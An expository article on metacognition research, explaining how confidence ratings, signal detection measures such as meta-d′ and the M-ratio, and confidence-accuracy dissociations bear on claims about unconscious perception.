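# Whether confidence judgements can track information without conscious access

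## Why would confidence tell us anything about consciousness?

Confidence judgements are reports, ratings or bets that express how likely people think their decisions are to be correct. People tend to be surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. On and off since the 1880s, psychologists have used that tendency to work out whether someone was conscious of the information behind an answer. This practice assumes that people can evaluate a decision only by using conscious information. If that is false, confidence could track information that never reached consciousness, and researchers would need to re-examine much of the evidence on unconscious perception and learning.

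Many of the experiments use masking, which makes a brief image hard to see by showing another image just before or after it. On a single trial, a grating (a patch of parallel stripes) appears on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, then a pattern replaces it. The participant must then choose between two answers about which way the stripes ran, even if it feels like a guess. She also reports how clearly she saw the grating and how sure she is that her answer about the stripes was right.

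*Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* describes an experiment of this kind with 38 people. When the mask appeared 8.3 milliseconds after the start of the grating, they got the orientation wrong 49.4 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Their average ratings were 8 per cent of the way up the visibility scale and 11 per cent of the way up the confidence scale. With a gap of 133.3 milliseconds, errors fell to 4.1 per cent and both average ratings rose above 80 per cent. The disputes concern the trials between these extremes, where people say that they saw nothing but still pick the right orientation more often than chance.

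Visibility and confidence rose together in that experiment, but they are different judgements. The experimenters asked people to base their visibility reports on their visual experience and their confidence ratings on their feeling that the orientation answer was correct. In *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence*, Rausch and Zehetleitner (2016) found that people looking at faint stimuli reported confidence more readily than they reported seeing.

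Psychologists call the choice about the stripes a type 1 task, meaning a decision about the world. Rating one's confidence in that choice is a type 2 task, a judgement about one's own decision. Someone can do well at the first task and badly at the second. Suppose she is right on 70 trials out of 100 but gives high confidence ratings to the same proportion of her correct answers as of her errors. She has some information about the stripes, but her ratings don't distinguish her correct answers from her errors. Confidence tracks accuracy when ratings are higher, on average, for correct decisions than for errors.

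The level of confidence alone is a poor guide to consciousness. In *Confidence in consciousness research*, Michel imagines experimenters who pay a participant a hundred dollars for each "guess" response. Any sensible participant would answer "guess" on every trial, even though his perception hadn't changed. Researchers therefore look for a pattern over many trials rather than trying to judge any single one.

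### What counts as conscious

In this literature, "conscious" usually refers to conscious access, which means that information is available to a person for deliberate report, reasoning and control of action. Phenomenal experience, or what it is like for the person to see the stripes, is a different notion, and some theorists hold that people experience more than they can access. *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations from 32 researchers with varied theoretical views, takes no position on whether they do. It counts processing as conscious when the person could report having perceived the content if asked.

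Experimenters still need a way to establish that somebody did not perceive something. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025) describe two standards in *New methods, old questions*. A stimulus is below the objective threshold of awareness when the person does no better than chance at telling it from the alternatives. It is below the subjective threshold when the person reports no awareness of it, however accurate their choices are.

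The gap between the objective and subjective thresholds can be large. Dienes (2004), in *Assumptions of Subjective Measures of Unconscious Mental States*, describes a 1980s experiment in which Jim Cheesman and Philip Merikle flashed one of four colour words, followed by a mask. They shortened the interval between word and mask until participants estimated their own accuracy at 25 per cent, which was chance. Participants were actually right 66 per cent of the time. Someone who trusts the objective threshold would say they saw the words dimly but were too cautious to report it, while someone who trusts the subjective threshold would call this unconscious perception, meaning above-chance sensitivity to something the person does not consciously see.

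Stockart and colleagues concede that there is currently no definitive way to decide between these readings. In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, Phillips argues that the disagreement would persist even if every laboratory adopted their recommendations, because it stems from differences in theory.

Confidence ratings are subjective measures because they come from the person's own assessment. They are attractive because they refer to answers that an experimenter can score. When someone says "I am fairly sure I got that one," the experimenter can check whether the answer was right, whereas nobody else can check a report such as "I saw a faint blur."

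### From finger pressures to two criteria

The oldest data of this sort come from touch. In *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1884), Peirce and Jastrow argued against the doctrine that there is a smallest perceptible difference between two sensations, below which people should be right only half the time. They served as their own subjects. One man rested a finger against an adapted post-office scale, which pressed on it. The other, behind a screen, added a small weight and then removed it, or did the reverse, in an order set by shuffling playing cards. The observer said which order he had felt and rated his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that he had so little preference that "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all" and 3 meant as much confidence as one could have about such sensations.

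Peirce gave the mark 0 to 706 of his 1,125 answers, and only 38 per cent of those were wrong, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Jastrow gave 0 to 1,123 of his 1,975 answers, and 30 per cent of those were wrong. So both men were detecting differences in pressure while feeling that they had no basis for their answers. Yet their marks also tracked their accuracy. Peirce's error rate fell to 18, 10 and 3 per cent at marks 1, 2 and 3, and Jastrow's fell to 16, 6 and 3 per cent.

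Peirce and Jastrow warned that a 0 meant only that the observer noticed no preference when he attended as closely as he conveniently could. It did not prove that he had none. The link between marks and errors is also weaker evidence than it looks that the observer could evaluate his own answers. He knew which two pressures were being compared, each block of 25 trials used a single added weight, and the totals combine weights of 15, 30 and 60 grams. If he simply gave higher marks in the 60-gram blocks, that would have produced part of the link without his evaluating any single answer.

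Jastrow's use of the confidence scale also shifted. When he switched to lighter weights, his accuracy improved, but his confidence fell so far that he rated 93 per cent of his answers 0. The paper attributes this to his no longer having a fresh memory of how the 60-gram difference felt to compare with.

A century later, Zoltán Dienes and colleagues turned the two patterns into explicit rules. Knowledge is unconscious by the guessing criterion if people perform above chance on the trials they call guesses. It is unconscious by the zero-correlation criterion if confidence is unrelated to accuracy across all trials.

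The figures from 1884 satisfy the guessing criterion but fail the zero-correlation criterion. In *Subjective measures of unconscious knowledge*, Dienes calls such a result typical, because people in most tasks rely on both conscious and unconscious knowledge. Researchers still use both criteria. *Implicit learning of unfamiliar tone sandhi patterns in lexical recognition*, a study of how listeners learn the rules by which a syllable's tone changes next to other tones, presents them as ways to gauge whether learners knew what they had learned.

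### Two inferences

Behind these practices lie two arguments that are easy to run together. Inference (a) goes from a missing link to unconscious information:

1. The person's decisions are better than chance, so they draw on information about the stimulus.
2. The person's confidence does not track the accuracy of those decisions.
3. If the information had been conscious, confidence would have tracked accuracy.
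4. So the information was unconscious.

Inference (b) goes from an observed link to conscious information:

1. The person's decisions are better than chance, so they draw on information about the stimulus.
2. The person's confidence tracks the accuracy of those decisions.
3. If the information had been unconscious, confidence would not have tracked accuracy.
4. So the information was conscious.

The third step is the crucial one in each inference, but it makes a different claim in each. Inference (a) requires that conscious information always shows up in confidence, while inference (b) requires that only conscious information does. Timmermans and Cleeremans (2015), in *How can we measure awareness?*, call a measure of awareness exhaustive if it picks up all conscious knowledge and exclusive if it picks up only conscious knowledge. An exhaustive measure would justify inference (a), and an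 exclusive one would justify inference (b). A researcher could consistently accept either inference and reject the other.

Two families of theories of consciousness support the premise of inference (a). On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the person has, or could have, a thought about being in that state. Someone who consciously sees the stripes can therefore think "I see them" and can tell seeing from guessing. On theories that equate consciousness with global availability, a person can use conscious information for any purpose, including judging whether they know something. Dienes argues that both families support using confidence ratings for this reason.

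But people can tell that they are applying a rule even when the rule is a bad one. Dienes and Perner, in *Assumptions of a subjective measure of consciousness*, describe a learner who draws a definite rule from some examples, applies it with full conviction, and sorts new cases no better than chance. Her confidence reflects her conscious state perfectly but is unrelated to her accuracy. Step 1 would exclude her because she performs no better than chance, but it would not exclude a learner whose rule is half right and who is equally confident in the right and wrong halves.

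Theory gives less support to the premise of inference (b). A higher-order theorist may accept it, on the view that well-founded confidence already amounts to awareness of one's own knowledge. But global availability doesn't guarantee it. Even if conscious information is available for every use, unconscious information might still be available for a few, possibly including confidence judgements. Michel defends only a graded version of the premise, on which people evaluate their decisions less well when the information is unconscious. On that version, good tracking is evidence of awareness but doesn't prove it.

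Inference (b) nonetheless appears in the literature. *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects*, a study of how people fill in the hidden parts of things, cites earlier work according to which a correlation between confidence and accuracy predicts awareness. The same passage also lists apparent exceptions, including blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to things they say they cannot see.

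### Evidence, decision and confidence

A trial contains at least three things a person could be conscious of: the evidence, such as what the visual system registered about the stripes; the decision that they ran one way and not the other; and the feeling of being more or less sure. The phrase "the information" in both arguments wrongly implies that there is only one.

In the laboratory, people are ordinarily conscious of their decision, because they have just pressed a key to report it, and of their confidence, because somebody has asked them to rate it. Outside the laboratory, they may be unaware of either or both. Dienes explains that, in the philosopher David Rosenthal's higher-order theory, the thought "I see stripes" makes the seeing conscious, but the thought itself is conscious only if the person has a further thought about it.

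Most of the difficulty is that the evidence behind a confident judgement may be unconscious. Native speakers can tell at once, confidently and reliably, that a sentence is ungrammatical, although few of them could state the rule. Dienes uses this case to argue that a confidence rating tests whether people are aware of knowing the answer, but not whether they are aware of the knowledge that produced it. Timmermans and Cleeremans likewise warn that a confident gut feeling may reflect unconscious influences. Michel discusses a perceptual example in which a person in a crowded place suddenly feels watched, looks up and meets someone's eyes. One explanation is that unconsciously seeing the face produced her conscious belief that she was being watched.

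If such cases are what they seem, a conscious feeling can be based on unconscious evidence. When such feelings also distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the result is unconscious metacognition, which is above-chance evaluation of one's own decisions using information one is not aware of. Inference (b) would then fail as a claim about the evidence. It might still hold as a claim about the decision, but most people who use it want to conclude much more than that.

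In the table below, "information" means the evidence behind the decision. Inference (a) is safe only if no cases fall in the upper right cell, where the information is conscious but confidence does not track accuracy. Inference (b) is safe only if no cases fall in the lower left cell.

| | Confidence tracks accuracy | Confidence does not track accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Information conscious** | A passenger reads out number plates, is sure of the near ones and doubtful of the distant ones, and makes most of her mistakes on the distant ones. | A tourist clearly remembers every phrase from a phrasebook with some misprints, and is as sure of the misprinted phrases as of the rest. |
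| **Information not conscious** | A native speaker judges which sentences are grammatical, is surer when he is right than when he is wrong, and cannot state the rules he relies on. | Someone keeps picking the heavier of two nearly equal parcels, is right more often than chance, and feels every time that she is merely guessing. |

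## How is the link between confidence and accuracy measured?

Most people in experiments fall between two extremes: the native speaker who is surer when he is right, and the person who feels that she is guessing every time. Researchers therefore need a number for metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates correct decisions from errors.

Two other things can be mistaken for a close link between confidence and accuracy. One is skill at the task itself, because someone who sees the stimulus well can also more easily tell which of her answers are good. The other is metacognitive bias, the tendency to give high or low confidence ratings regardless of accuracy. *Metacognitive Information Theory* plots the ratings of three people in one experiment with tilted gratings. One kept to the low end of the confidence scale, another kept to the high end, and the third lay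 in between. Their average ratings do not show which of them knew best when they were right.

To keep skill, bias and sensitivity apart, psychologists use signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty that dates from the 1950s.

### Noise, criterion and d′

Nerve cells respond differently each time the same image is shown. Signal detection theory therefore represents the effect of a stimulus on a given trial as a single, partly random number, the internal evidence x. Suppose that each grating tilts left or right, and that the evidence averages −0.5 for left-tilted gratings and +0.5 for right-tilted ones. Around each average, the values form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the two curves overlap heavily. A value of +0.2 is slightly more likely after a right-tilted grating, but left-tilted gratings often produce it too.

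The observer sets a criterion and answers "right" when the evidence is above it and "left" when it is below. With the criterion at 0, she answers "right" to 69 per cent of the right-tilted gratings (her hit rate) and 31 per cent of the left-tilted ones (her false-alarm rate). Overall, she is correct 69 per cent of the time.

Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, give the formula that recovers her sensitivity from these two rates:

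d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.69) is 0.5 and z(0.31) is −0.5. Here d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, which means the two averages are one standard deviation of the noise apart.

The percentage of correct answers is a simpler score than d′, but it changes when the criterion moves. Suppose the observer raises her criterion to +0.5 because the experimenter starts fining her for wrongly answering "right". Her hit rate drops to 50 per cent and her false-alarm rate to 16 per cent, so she is now correct only 67 per cent of the time. Her eyesight has not got worse, and d′ is still z(0.50) − z(0.16) = 1. As the criterion moves across its range, the pairs of hit and false-alarm rates trace a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In many tasks, as Maniscalco and Lau note, real observers'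 rates lie close to the curve the theory predicts, and this is the main reason for trusting d′.

### Confidence as distance from the criterion

The same number x can also supply the observer's confidence. At any value of x, the bell curve for right-tilted gratings is e^(d′x) times as high as the curve for left-tilted ones. If both tilts are equally common, that ratio gives the odds that the grating tilted right. With the criterion at 0, the chance that her answer is correct is therefore

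1 / (1 + e^(−d′|x|))

where |x| is the distance of the evidence from the criterion. With d′ = 1 this comes to 55 per cent at x = 0.2 and 82 per cent at x = 1.5. Evidence close to the criterion could easily have fallen on the other side of it, while distant evidence is rarely misleading.

Suppose now that she reports confidence whenever |x| exceeds 1. In 1,000 trials she can expect roughly these results:

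| | Confident | Not confident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 308 | 383 | 691 |
| **Wrong** | 67 | 242 | 309 |
| **Total** | 375 | 625 | 1,000 |

She is right on 82 per cent of the confident trials and 61 per cent of the others. Her type 2 hit rate, the share of her correct answers that she gives with confidence, is 308 out of 691, or 0.45. Her type 2 false-alarm rate, the share of her errors that she makes with confidence, is 67 out of 309, or 0.22.

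Her confidence tracks her accuracy, but the calculation has no term for consciousness. It uses only a noisy number, a threshold for the answer and another threshold on each side of it for the confidence rating. Anyone could produce the same table from a spreadsheet of random numbers. So only experiments can support the third step of inference (b), that unconscious information would not have shown up in confidence.

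The table also shows a problem with the guessing criterion. If the observer calls every trial in the second column a guess, she is right on 61 per cent of her guesses, so the rule classes her knowledge on those trials as unconscious. But she used all her evidence for her ratings as well as for her answers. She just required a lot of evidence before calling an answer better than a guess. If she had called only the trials with evidence within 0.1 of the decision criterion guesses, she would have been right on 51 per cent of them. Researchers call this the criterion problem. A report of "guess" or "unseen" may mean only that the evidence fell below a cautious threshold.

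### Using the d′ formula twice

A confidence rating is itself a decision about whether the trial just completed was correct or an error. In 2001, Kunimoto, Miller and Pashler proposed scoring these decisions by putting the type 2 hit and false-alarm rates into the d′ formula. They wanted a measure of awareness that would not depend on how freely people gave high ratings, and they assumed that confidence should reflect awareness.

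For the observer above, the score is z(0.45) − z(0.22), or about 0.65. If she lowers her threshold for reporting confidence to a distance of 0.1 from the criterion, the score drops to 0.40. If she raises the threshold to 2, the score rises to 0.75. A measure free of bias would have stayed the same, because neither her evidence nor her use of it has changed.

Galvin and colleagues had identified the mathematical fault by 2003. The d′ formula is correct when the evidence in each of the two groups of trials follows a bell curve. But people answer "right" only when the evidence is above the criterion, so the distributions for correct and mistaken "right" answers are both bell curves with one side cut off. No stretching of the scale turns both into bell curves at once.

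Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, calculated how much thresholds can distort the type 2 score. With d′ fixed at 1 and none of the rates near 0 or 1, they could move the score between 0.40 and 0.95 by shifting thresholds. More extreme settings made it negative. For example, an observer who sets her criterion at +0.5, is sure of all her "left" answers and is never sure of a "right" one will be confident in 63 per cent of her correct answers and 76 per cent of her errors, which gives a score of about −0.4. Hardly anyone would use a confidence scale in that way, but a measure of how much information reaches the ratings should not go below zero because someone's thresholds are unusual.

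Evans and Azzopardi confirmed the fault in the laboratory in 2007. They suspected that the original experiments had hidden it by constraining how many high and low ratings people gave. When they removed the constraint, the score varied with bias in every participant. Claims about awareness that rest on this measure therefore need a fresh analysis of the data.

### The type 2 curve and its area

Another approach uses every possible confidence threshold. On a four-point scale, the researcher can count only the 4s as confident, or the 3s and 4s, or everything above 1. Each threshold gives a type 2 hit rate and a type 2 false-alarm rate, which are plotted as a point, and the line through these points is the type 2 ROC curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen error, with ties counted as half. The area is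 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to accuracy, and 1 if every correct answer received a higher rating than every error.

The observer with d′ = 1 would have an area of 0.66 if she rated her confidence on a fine scale by the distance of the evidence from her criterion. Raising the contrast of the gratings moves the averages out to −1 and +1, so d′ becomes 2. She is then right 84 per cent of the time, and her area rises to 0.80, although she rates her confidence by the same rule and has not become a better judge of herself. Evidence at a distance of 1.5 now makes her answer 95 per cent likely to be correct, up from 82 per cent. The noise must also be larger to push the evidence far onto the wrong side, so her errors cluster near the criterion, where her confidence is low.

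The same dependence causes more trouble when sensitivity is low, which is where researchers look for unconscious perception. If a grating is so heavily masked that d′ = 0.2, an observer can get 54 per cent of trials correct. Suppose she uses all the evidence for her ratings and reports confidence when it lies more than a distance of 1 from her decision criterion. She will be confident in 34 per cent of her correct answers and 29 per cent of her errors. In an experiment with 200 trials, the standard error of that difference is about 7 percentage points, so the 5-point gap would usually go undetected. Her data would then seem to meet the zero-correlation criterion, and a researcher who applied inference (a) would conclude that her information was unconscious. That conclusion would be unjustified, because no observer with so little evidence could be expected to show a clear link in so few trials.

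The area also depends on bias in the type 1 task. Galvin and colleagues found that it changes with the criterion for choosing between the two stimuli, even when the ratings use all the evidence.

### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Maniscalco and Lau express metacognitive sensitivity in the same units as d′. Their measure, meta-d′, is the d′ that a person would need to show the observed relation between confidence and accuracy if she based her confidence ratings on exactly the same evidence as her decisions. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's actual d′ gives the M-ratio, a measure of metacognitive efficiency.

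Suppose a second observer has a d′ of 2 and a criterion midway between the two averages, so she is right 84 per cent of the time. She is confident in 45 per cent of her correct answers and 22 per cent of her errors. An ideal self-evaluator with the same d′, who was also confident in 22 per cent of errors, would be confident in 68 per cent of correct answers. Her type 2 rates match those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1, so her meta-d′ is 1 and her M-ratio is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. The first observer has the same type 2 rates but a d′ of only 1, so her M-ratio is 1.

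More than one value of meta-d′ can match the overall type 2 rates, so researchers compute the rates separately for each answer, such as "left" and "right". With real data, a single value seldom satisfies all the resulting equations exactly, so researchers use a computer program to search for the value that comes closest.

For an ideal self-evaluator, meta-d′ equals d′ wherever she sets her thresholds, a property the 2001 measure lacked. Barrett and colleagues also tested meta-d′ on simulated observers who were not ideal. When these observers based their confidence ratings on a decayed version of the evidence, meta-d′ was lower than d′ and barely changed with the thresholds. It was higher than d′ when the ratings also drew on evidence that arrived after the decision. Meta-d′ became unstable as the rates used to calculate it approached 0 or 1, and Barrett and colleagues advise excluding cases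 where any rate is below 0.05 or above 0.95.

These results support the M-ratio as a summary of how much of the usable evidence is reflected in the ratings, but they do not show that it measures consciousness. An M-ratio of 0.5, for example, could result from random variation in how an observer uses the rating scale, rather than from her being unconscious of half of her evidence.

The assumption of equal scatter also matters. In the grating example, both bell curves had a standard deviation of 1. When people judge whether a stimulus was present at all, the evidence may vary more on trials with a stimulus than on trials without one. Maniscalco and Lau simulated observers with unequal scatter and found that a model with equal scatter could fit the resulting data well if it allowed self-evaluation to be better for one answer than for the other. A model with unequal scatter could likewise fit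 data from simulated observers who had equal scatter but evaluated one answer better than the other. An apparent difference in how well people evaluate their "present" and "absent" answers may therefore come from unequal scatter in the evidence.

### How cautious raters get lower scores

The correction for bias works in theory because the ideal observer's thresholds are perfectly steady, but people's thresholds apparently vary. In *The Nature of Metacognitive Inefficiency in Perceptual Decision Making*, Shekhar and Rahnev (2021) took five sets of confidence ratings on four-point scales. They reduced each set to two levels in three ways, counting a rating as confident if it was at least 2, at least 3, or exactly 4. The decisions were identical each time, so d′ could not change, but in all five datasets the M-ratio was lower under the strictest cutoff than under the most lenient one.

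In one experiment, 20 people each judged 2,800 noisy gratings and rated their confidence on a continuous scale from 50 to 100. The scale could be divided into low and high confidence at 49 different points, and the M-ratio declined steadily as the cutoff for high confidence got stricter. The M-ratio did behave as intended when the task got easier. Across three levels of contrast, average d′ rose from 0.89 to 1.51 to 2.55, and meta-d′ and the type 2 area rose too, but the M-ratio showed no reliable change.

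One explanation is that the thresholds for confidence vary from trial to trial, and vary more the further they are from the decision criterion. Someone who gives high ratings only when the evidence is very strong therefore uses a less consistent threshold. A model built on this idea fitted the ratings better than models with constant thresholds or with the same variability at every threshold. Its single parameter for the amount of variability, called metacognitive noise, can itself be used to measure the link between confidence and accuracy.

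A two-point scale can leave some cells nearly empty, which distorts the estimates. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2021), in *Examining the robustness of the relationship between metacognitive efficiency and metacognitive bias*, therefore shortened a four-point scale to three points, using data from three online tasks with more than 400 people each. They did this in two ways, merging the two lowest ratings to simulate a less confident person and the two highest to simulate a more confident one. Merging the two highest gave higher M-ratios in all three tasks, by 0.31, 0.30 and 0.14 standard deviations. People with higher average confidence also tended to have higher M-ratios, but only weakly. The correlation was 0.13 in the first task, 0.16 in the second and close to zero in the third.

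Effects of this size will not make a good self-evaluator look like a bad one, but they matter when comparing conditions in which people use the confidence scale differently. People are likely to do so when some stimuli are clearly visible and others barely visible. If they give fewer high ratings when they see little, their M-ratio may drop for that reason alone.

*Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* reports that the M-ratio also depends on people's caution, meaning how much evidence they collect before they answer. This dependence appeared in simulations, in data where experimenters manipulated the trade-off between speed and accuracy, and in four datasets where people had no instructions about either. The paper proposes replacing the M-ratio with the v-ratio, which accounts for how evidence builds up over time.

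### Seventeen measures compared

The M-ratio has many documented faults, but no better measure has displaced it. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared it with 16 alternatives on data from six experiments, all of which used perceptual tasks with two possible answers.

He first checked whether each measure responds to metacognition. In a small share of trials, he lowered the confidence rating by one point if the answer was correct and raised it by one if the answer was wrong, to make the ratings less informative. This lowered all 17 scores. In one dataset, altering 2 per cent of the trials cut average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98, and altering 6 per cent cut it to 0.72.

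The measures differed much more in how far they were affected by factors that should not change them. The table gives the average change in five of them, in standard deviations, when the task becomes easier and when the ratings shift towards high confidence. A perfect measure would have zeros in both columns.

| Measure | Easier task | Higher average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the type 2 ROC curve | +2.29 | +0.51 |
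| Meta-d′ | +2.47 | +0.44 |
| Meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 | +0.43 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | +0.27 |
| Metacognitive noise | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Dividing a measure by d′ removes most of the influence of difficulty but slightly overcorrects. Subtracting d′ overcorrects badly, and Rahnev advises against using difference scores to correct for task performance. Bias towards one of the two answers had no clear effect on any measure, but the only dataset suitable for testing this had ten participants.

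Scores from odd and even trials had correlations above 0.83 for every measure once there were at least 100 trials per person, but the average correlation was 0.42 with 50 trials. Scores agreed much less between days. Even with 400 trials, the M-ratio's reliability from one day to another was 0.42, against 0.84 for d′. This between-day result comes from a single dataset, and it matters less for experiments that compare conditions within the same people, but it weakens any claim that a particular person is a good or bad judge of her own perception.

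Rahnev concludes that no current measure clearly outperforms the M-ratio, but that measures derived from an explicit model of how confidence ratings go wrong, such as metacognitive noise, should eventually replace it. The M-ratio's independence from task performance is also less certain than his averages suggest. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* notes that both real data and simulations with metacognitive noise have called that independence into question.

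He also warns that mixing levels of difficulty inflates the scores. Suppose half the trials are easy, with 95 per cent correct, and half are hard, with 55 per cent correct. A participant who is confident on every easy trial and on no hard one will be confident in 63 per cent of her correct answers and only 10 per cent of her errors, without having evaluated any individual answer. Peirce and Jastrow's totals have the same weakness. The M-ratio's formula allows for only two stimuli, one for each answer. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* is one attempt to remove this restriction by modelling all levels of difficulty together.

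### Faint stimuli and single trials

The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, so it becomes unstable when d′ is small. Rahnev suggests aiming for d′ values above 1, or about 69 per cent correct, but this is hard to follow in experiments on unconscious perception, which often keep performance below that level on purpose. If an observer's true d′ is 0.2 and she completes 200 trials, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.18, so the estimate could easily be 0.02 or 0.38. Even if her meta-d′ came out at exactly 0.2, her M-ratio would be 10 in the first case and about 0.5 in the second.

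For very difficult tasks, Rahnev recommends checking the result against both uncorrected scores and difference scores, because task performance shifts them in opposite directions. A researcher who only wants to know whether confidence tracks accuracy at all can also test whether meta-d′ is above zero, without dividing it by d′. This test needs many trials, because on such tasks the link will be weak even in an ideal observer.

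Running more trials makes the score more precise, but it does not show whether the observer was conscious of the stimulus on any particular trial. Of the 375 confident answers in the worked example, 67 were wrong, and most of the unconfident ones were right. Whether an answer counts as confident also depends on a threshold the observer chooses. If she lowered it from 1 to 0.5, about 283 of the 1,000 trials would change from "not confident" to "confident" with the same evidence.

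Averaging also hides differences between trials. Two people could both have an M-ratio of 0.5 even if one bases every confidence rating on a degraded version of the evidence, while the other uses all of the evidence on some trials and none on the rest.

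## How do confidence and accuracy come apart?

Confidence can separate right answers from errors poorly. It can also be higher in one condition of an experiment than in another, even though accuracy is the same or lower. Rahnev (2026), in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, calls this second pattern a confidence-accuracy dissociation. In his example, someone can tell apples from oranges in noisy pictures exactly as well as apples from peaches, but is consistently more confident about one of the two comparisons.

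Perhaps the first case of accuracy rising while confidence fell came from memory research. In 1981 Endel Tulving showed people a series of pictures, then showed them pairs and asked which picture in each pair they had studied. When the new picture closely resembled the studied one beside it, people were right more often, but less confident, than when it resembled another picture from the series.

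Metacognitive bias alone cannot explain such a result, because a general liking for high ratings would raise them in both conditions.

Well over 50 studies have reported dissociations between confidence and accuracy in perceptual tasks. Researchers need to know what else can cause these dissociations before they can conclude that people who are accurate but unsure are using information they are not conscious of.

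### Strengthening both answers at once

A stronger stimulus normally raises both accuracy and confidence. Experimenters raise confidence alone by strengthening the evidence for both answers. In *Does perceptual confidence facilitate cognitive control?*, Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau (2015) showed 24 students a left-tilted and a right-tilted grating on top of each other, mixed with visual noise, for 33 milliseconds. The students judged which tilt had the higher contrast and rated their confidence on a four-point scale.

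In one condition the weaker grating had 35 per cent of the contrast of the stronger one. In the other it had 70 per cent, which makes the choice harder, so the experimenters made both gratings in this "strong" pair stand out more from the noise, aiming for 84 per cent correct in both conditions. Each student then completed 960 trials, which included harder versions of both pairs. Average d′ did not differ between the conditions, but average confidence was 2.42 with the strong pair and 2.17 with the weak pair. The extra confidence had no obvious use, as the students responded no more accurately to the strong pair when one tilt meant "press the key" and the other meant "don't press".

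Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016), in *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, got a similar result by making the motion in a display of dots less steady. Some dots moved together to the left or right while the rest jumped about at random. The strength of the shared motion was normally fixed for the whole trial, but in the volatile displays it changed with each video frame, 75 times a second, around the same average. Recordings from motion-sensitive areas of monkeys' brains suggested that this made the net motion signal more variable but hardly changed its average.

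Three people watched 200 milliseconds of motion, then reported its direction by looking at one of two tall targets. The point they chose on the target showed how sure they were. All three were more confident when the motion was volatile, mainly when it was also weak, but they were no more accurate. A monkey could take a small, certain reward instead of gambling on the direction, and it did so less often after volatile motion. When the researchers pooled all their experiments, they found that volatility slightly reduced accuracy, which makes the extra confidence even less justified.

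Other experiments have produced the opposite effect. Boldt, de Gardelle and Yeung (2017), in *The Impact of Evidence Reliability on Sensitivity and Bias in Decision Confidence*, asked people whether an array of coloured patches was redder or bluer on average. According to Rahnev, the arrays with a stronger average colour and more varied patches produced lower confidence. One possible reason is that people give little weight to unusual patches, though later modelling suggests this cannot be the whole explanation. Spence and colleagues (2016) also found a reversal, using dots that all moved roughly upwards. Most experiments still show higher confidence for stronger stimuli, but an explanation that predicts this every time is wrong.

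### Does confidence ignore the other answer?

The best-known explanation is the positive evidence bias. Samaha and Denison (2022) define it as a tendency to give too much weight to evidence for the chosen option (or, in some versions, the correct one) when judging confidence, even though the difficulty of the choice depends on the balance of evidence between the options. In Koizumi's experiment, the strong pair contained more evidence both for and against whichever tilt the student chose. If her confidence depended only on the evidence for her choice, she would be surer with the strong pair.

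Ariel Zylberberg, Pablo Barttfeld and Mariano Sigman proposed the idea in 2012 after tracing how random fluctuations in a stimulus affected people's responses. Fluctuations for and against an answer both influenced the choice, but only those in favour of the chosen answer influenced confidence. The method's weakness is that it relates confidence to what was on the screen, and nobody knows exactly how the brain turns that into evidence for a decision.

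Rahnev shows that if the bias is complete, confidence can rise as the task gets harder. Suppose people must decide which of two circles contains more dots, and their internal count for each circle varies around the true number with a standard deviation of 15. They are right 83 per cent of the time with 100 dots against 80, and 52 per cent of the time with 100 against 99. If they report high confidence whenever the higher count exceeds 110, they do so on 27 per cent of the easy trials and 43 per cent of the nearly impossible ones. In real experiments, confidence drops when the task gets that much harder. A rule based on the difference between the two counts also produces a drop. If people report high confidence whenever the counts differ by more than 15, they do so on 64 per cent of the easy trials and 48 per cent of the nearly impossible ones.

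The positive evidence model also has trouble explaining confidence in errors. On the standard account, making a task easier lowers confidence in the remaining errors, because they cluster near the criterion. Many experiments show this pattern, but the positive evidence model always predicts that confidence in errors will rise along with confidence in correct answers. When Shekhar and Rahnev compared 13 models of confidence in 2024, the positive evidence model ranked 12th and 11th on two datasets and second on a third, where confidence in errors did rise.

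A partial bias, in which people merely underweight contrary evidence, would avoid the absurd result with the dots. But Rahnev notes that at least one model comparison counted against this version too.

### Variance neglect

For most dissociations, Rahnev favours an alternative explanation called variance neglect, in which people fail to allow fully for how noisy their evidence is. The earlier observer with a d′ of 1 illustrates this. She is right 69 per cent of the time and confident on 38 per cent of trials.

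She then sees a second set of gratings that doubles both the averages, to −1 and +1, and the standard deviation, to 2. Her d′ is still 1 and she is still right 69 per cent of the time. To treat the two sets alike, she would have to move her confidence threshold from 1 to 2. If she leaves it at 1, she is confident on 66 per cent of trials.

Within each set, though, her confidence is still as informative as it can be given her thresholds, and her M-ratio is 1 for both sets. With the second set, she is right on 76 per cent of her confident trials and 56 per cent of the others. So her average confidence can differ greatly between sets at equal accuracy without her ratings losing any information.

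Volatile motion fits this account well. In the model that Zylberberg and colleagues use, the brain adds up evidence over time, and confidence depends on how far the total has moved from its starting point and how long that took. The extra noise in volatile displays moves the total away from its starting point faster. People who interpret a large total in the same way for steady and volatile displays will therefore be too confident about the volatile ones. A model in which the monkey interpreted both kinds of display in the same way fitted its bets much better than one in which it recognised volatile trials at once and adjusted for them. In a third model, the adjustment built up during the trial, but it was estimated to be only 1 per cent complete after one second of viewing. The motion contained enough information to identify 90 per cent of the volatile trials.

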